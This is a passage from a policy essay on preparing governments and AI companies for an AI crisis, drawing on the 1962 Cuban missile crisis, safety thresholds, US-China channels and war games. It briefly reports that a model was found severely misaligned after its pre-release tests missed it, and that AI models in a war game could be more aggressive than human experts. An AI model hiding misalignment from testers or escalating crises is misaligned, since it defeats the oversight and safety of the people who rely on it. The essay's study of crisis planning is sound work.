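Naming someone in advance saves time only if that person can recognize the danger and act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The right expert may also depend on the crisis, since someone who handles cyberattacks well may know little about biology or Chinese politics. Kennedy's directive of 22 October dealt with this sensibly by naming a core group and letting others attend when he needed them.

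Officials also need permission to skip slow procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the meeting of outside advisers that the US drug regulator held before authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. It took place almost a month after the main trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could shorten such notice periods for any emergency, without guessing which one will come.

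Companies and governments can also agree on thresholds, so that they do not have to argue about when to act. Some governments already require AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Thresholds have been tested in practice at least once, in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of its "Critical" threshold. But OpenAI both set that threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

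A threshold also covers only dangers that someone anticipated. Anthropic later found severe misalignment that its pre-release tests had not revealed. Public thresholds can create pressure to act, as Kennedy's September 1962 warning did.

Chan and colleagues propose that countries share information about incidents and agree to report early warning signs. The new channel between the United States and China could do some of this, though there is no public evidence that anyone has used it in a crisis. It would help less if the danger came from a company in another country, or if neither government knew what had happened. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety. Experts who already know one another might help in more kinds of crisis than an official channel would.

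People have also begun to rehearse for an AI crisis. Chan and colleagues recommend war games about an intelligence explosion and cite existing work by Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and RAND. They report no evidence on whether players make better decisions afterwards, and players may learn to expect the organizers' scenario.

Payne suggests that AI models could play thousands of crisis games, allowing far more variety. He adds that researchers first need to know where the models do and do not behave like people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

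*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* partly addresses the worry about preparing for the wrong crisis. It points out that most existing work deals with one threat or a few chosen scenarios, and recommends asking which abilities a government would need across many scenarios. Britain already does something similar for national emergencies in general, assessing what the whole government can do in response as well as ranking the risks.

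Events in 1962 give this approach some support. The Navy could enforce a quarantine with ships it might also have used in an invasion, and the Air Force could turn a radar built for tracking satellites toward Cuba. For AI, the equivalents might be secure records, staff who can investigate them, and tested ways to stop a computing workload, all of which would be useful after a theft, an accident or an attack. But a general list can hide important gaps, such as the Pentagon's lack of a plan for a limited strike.
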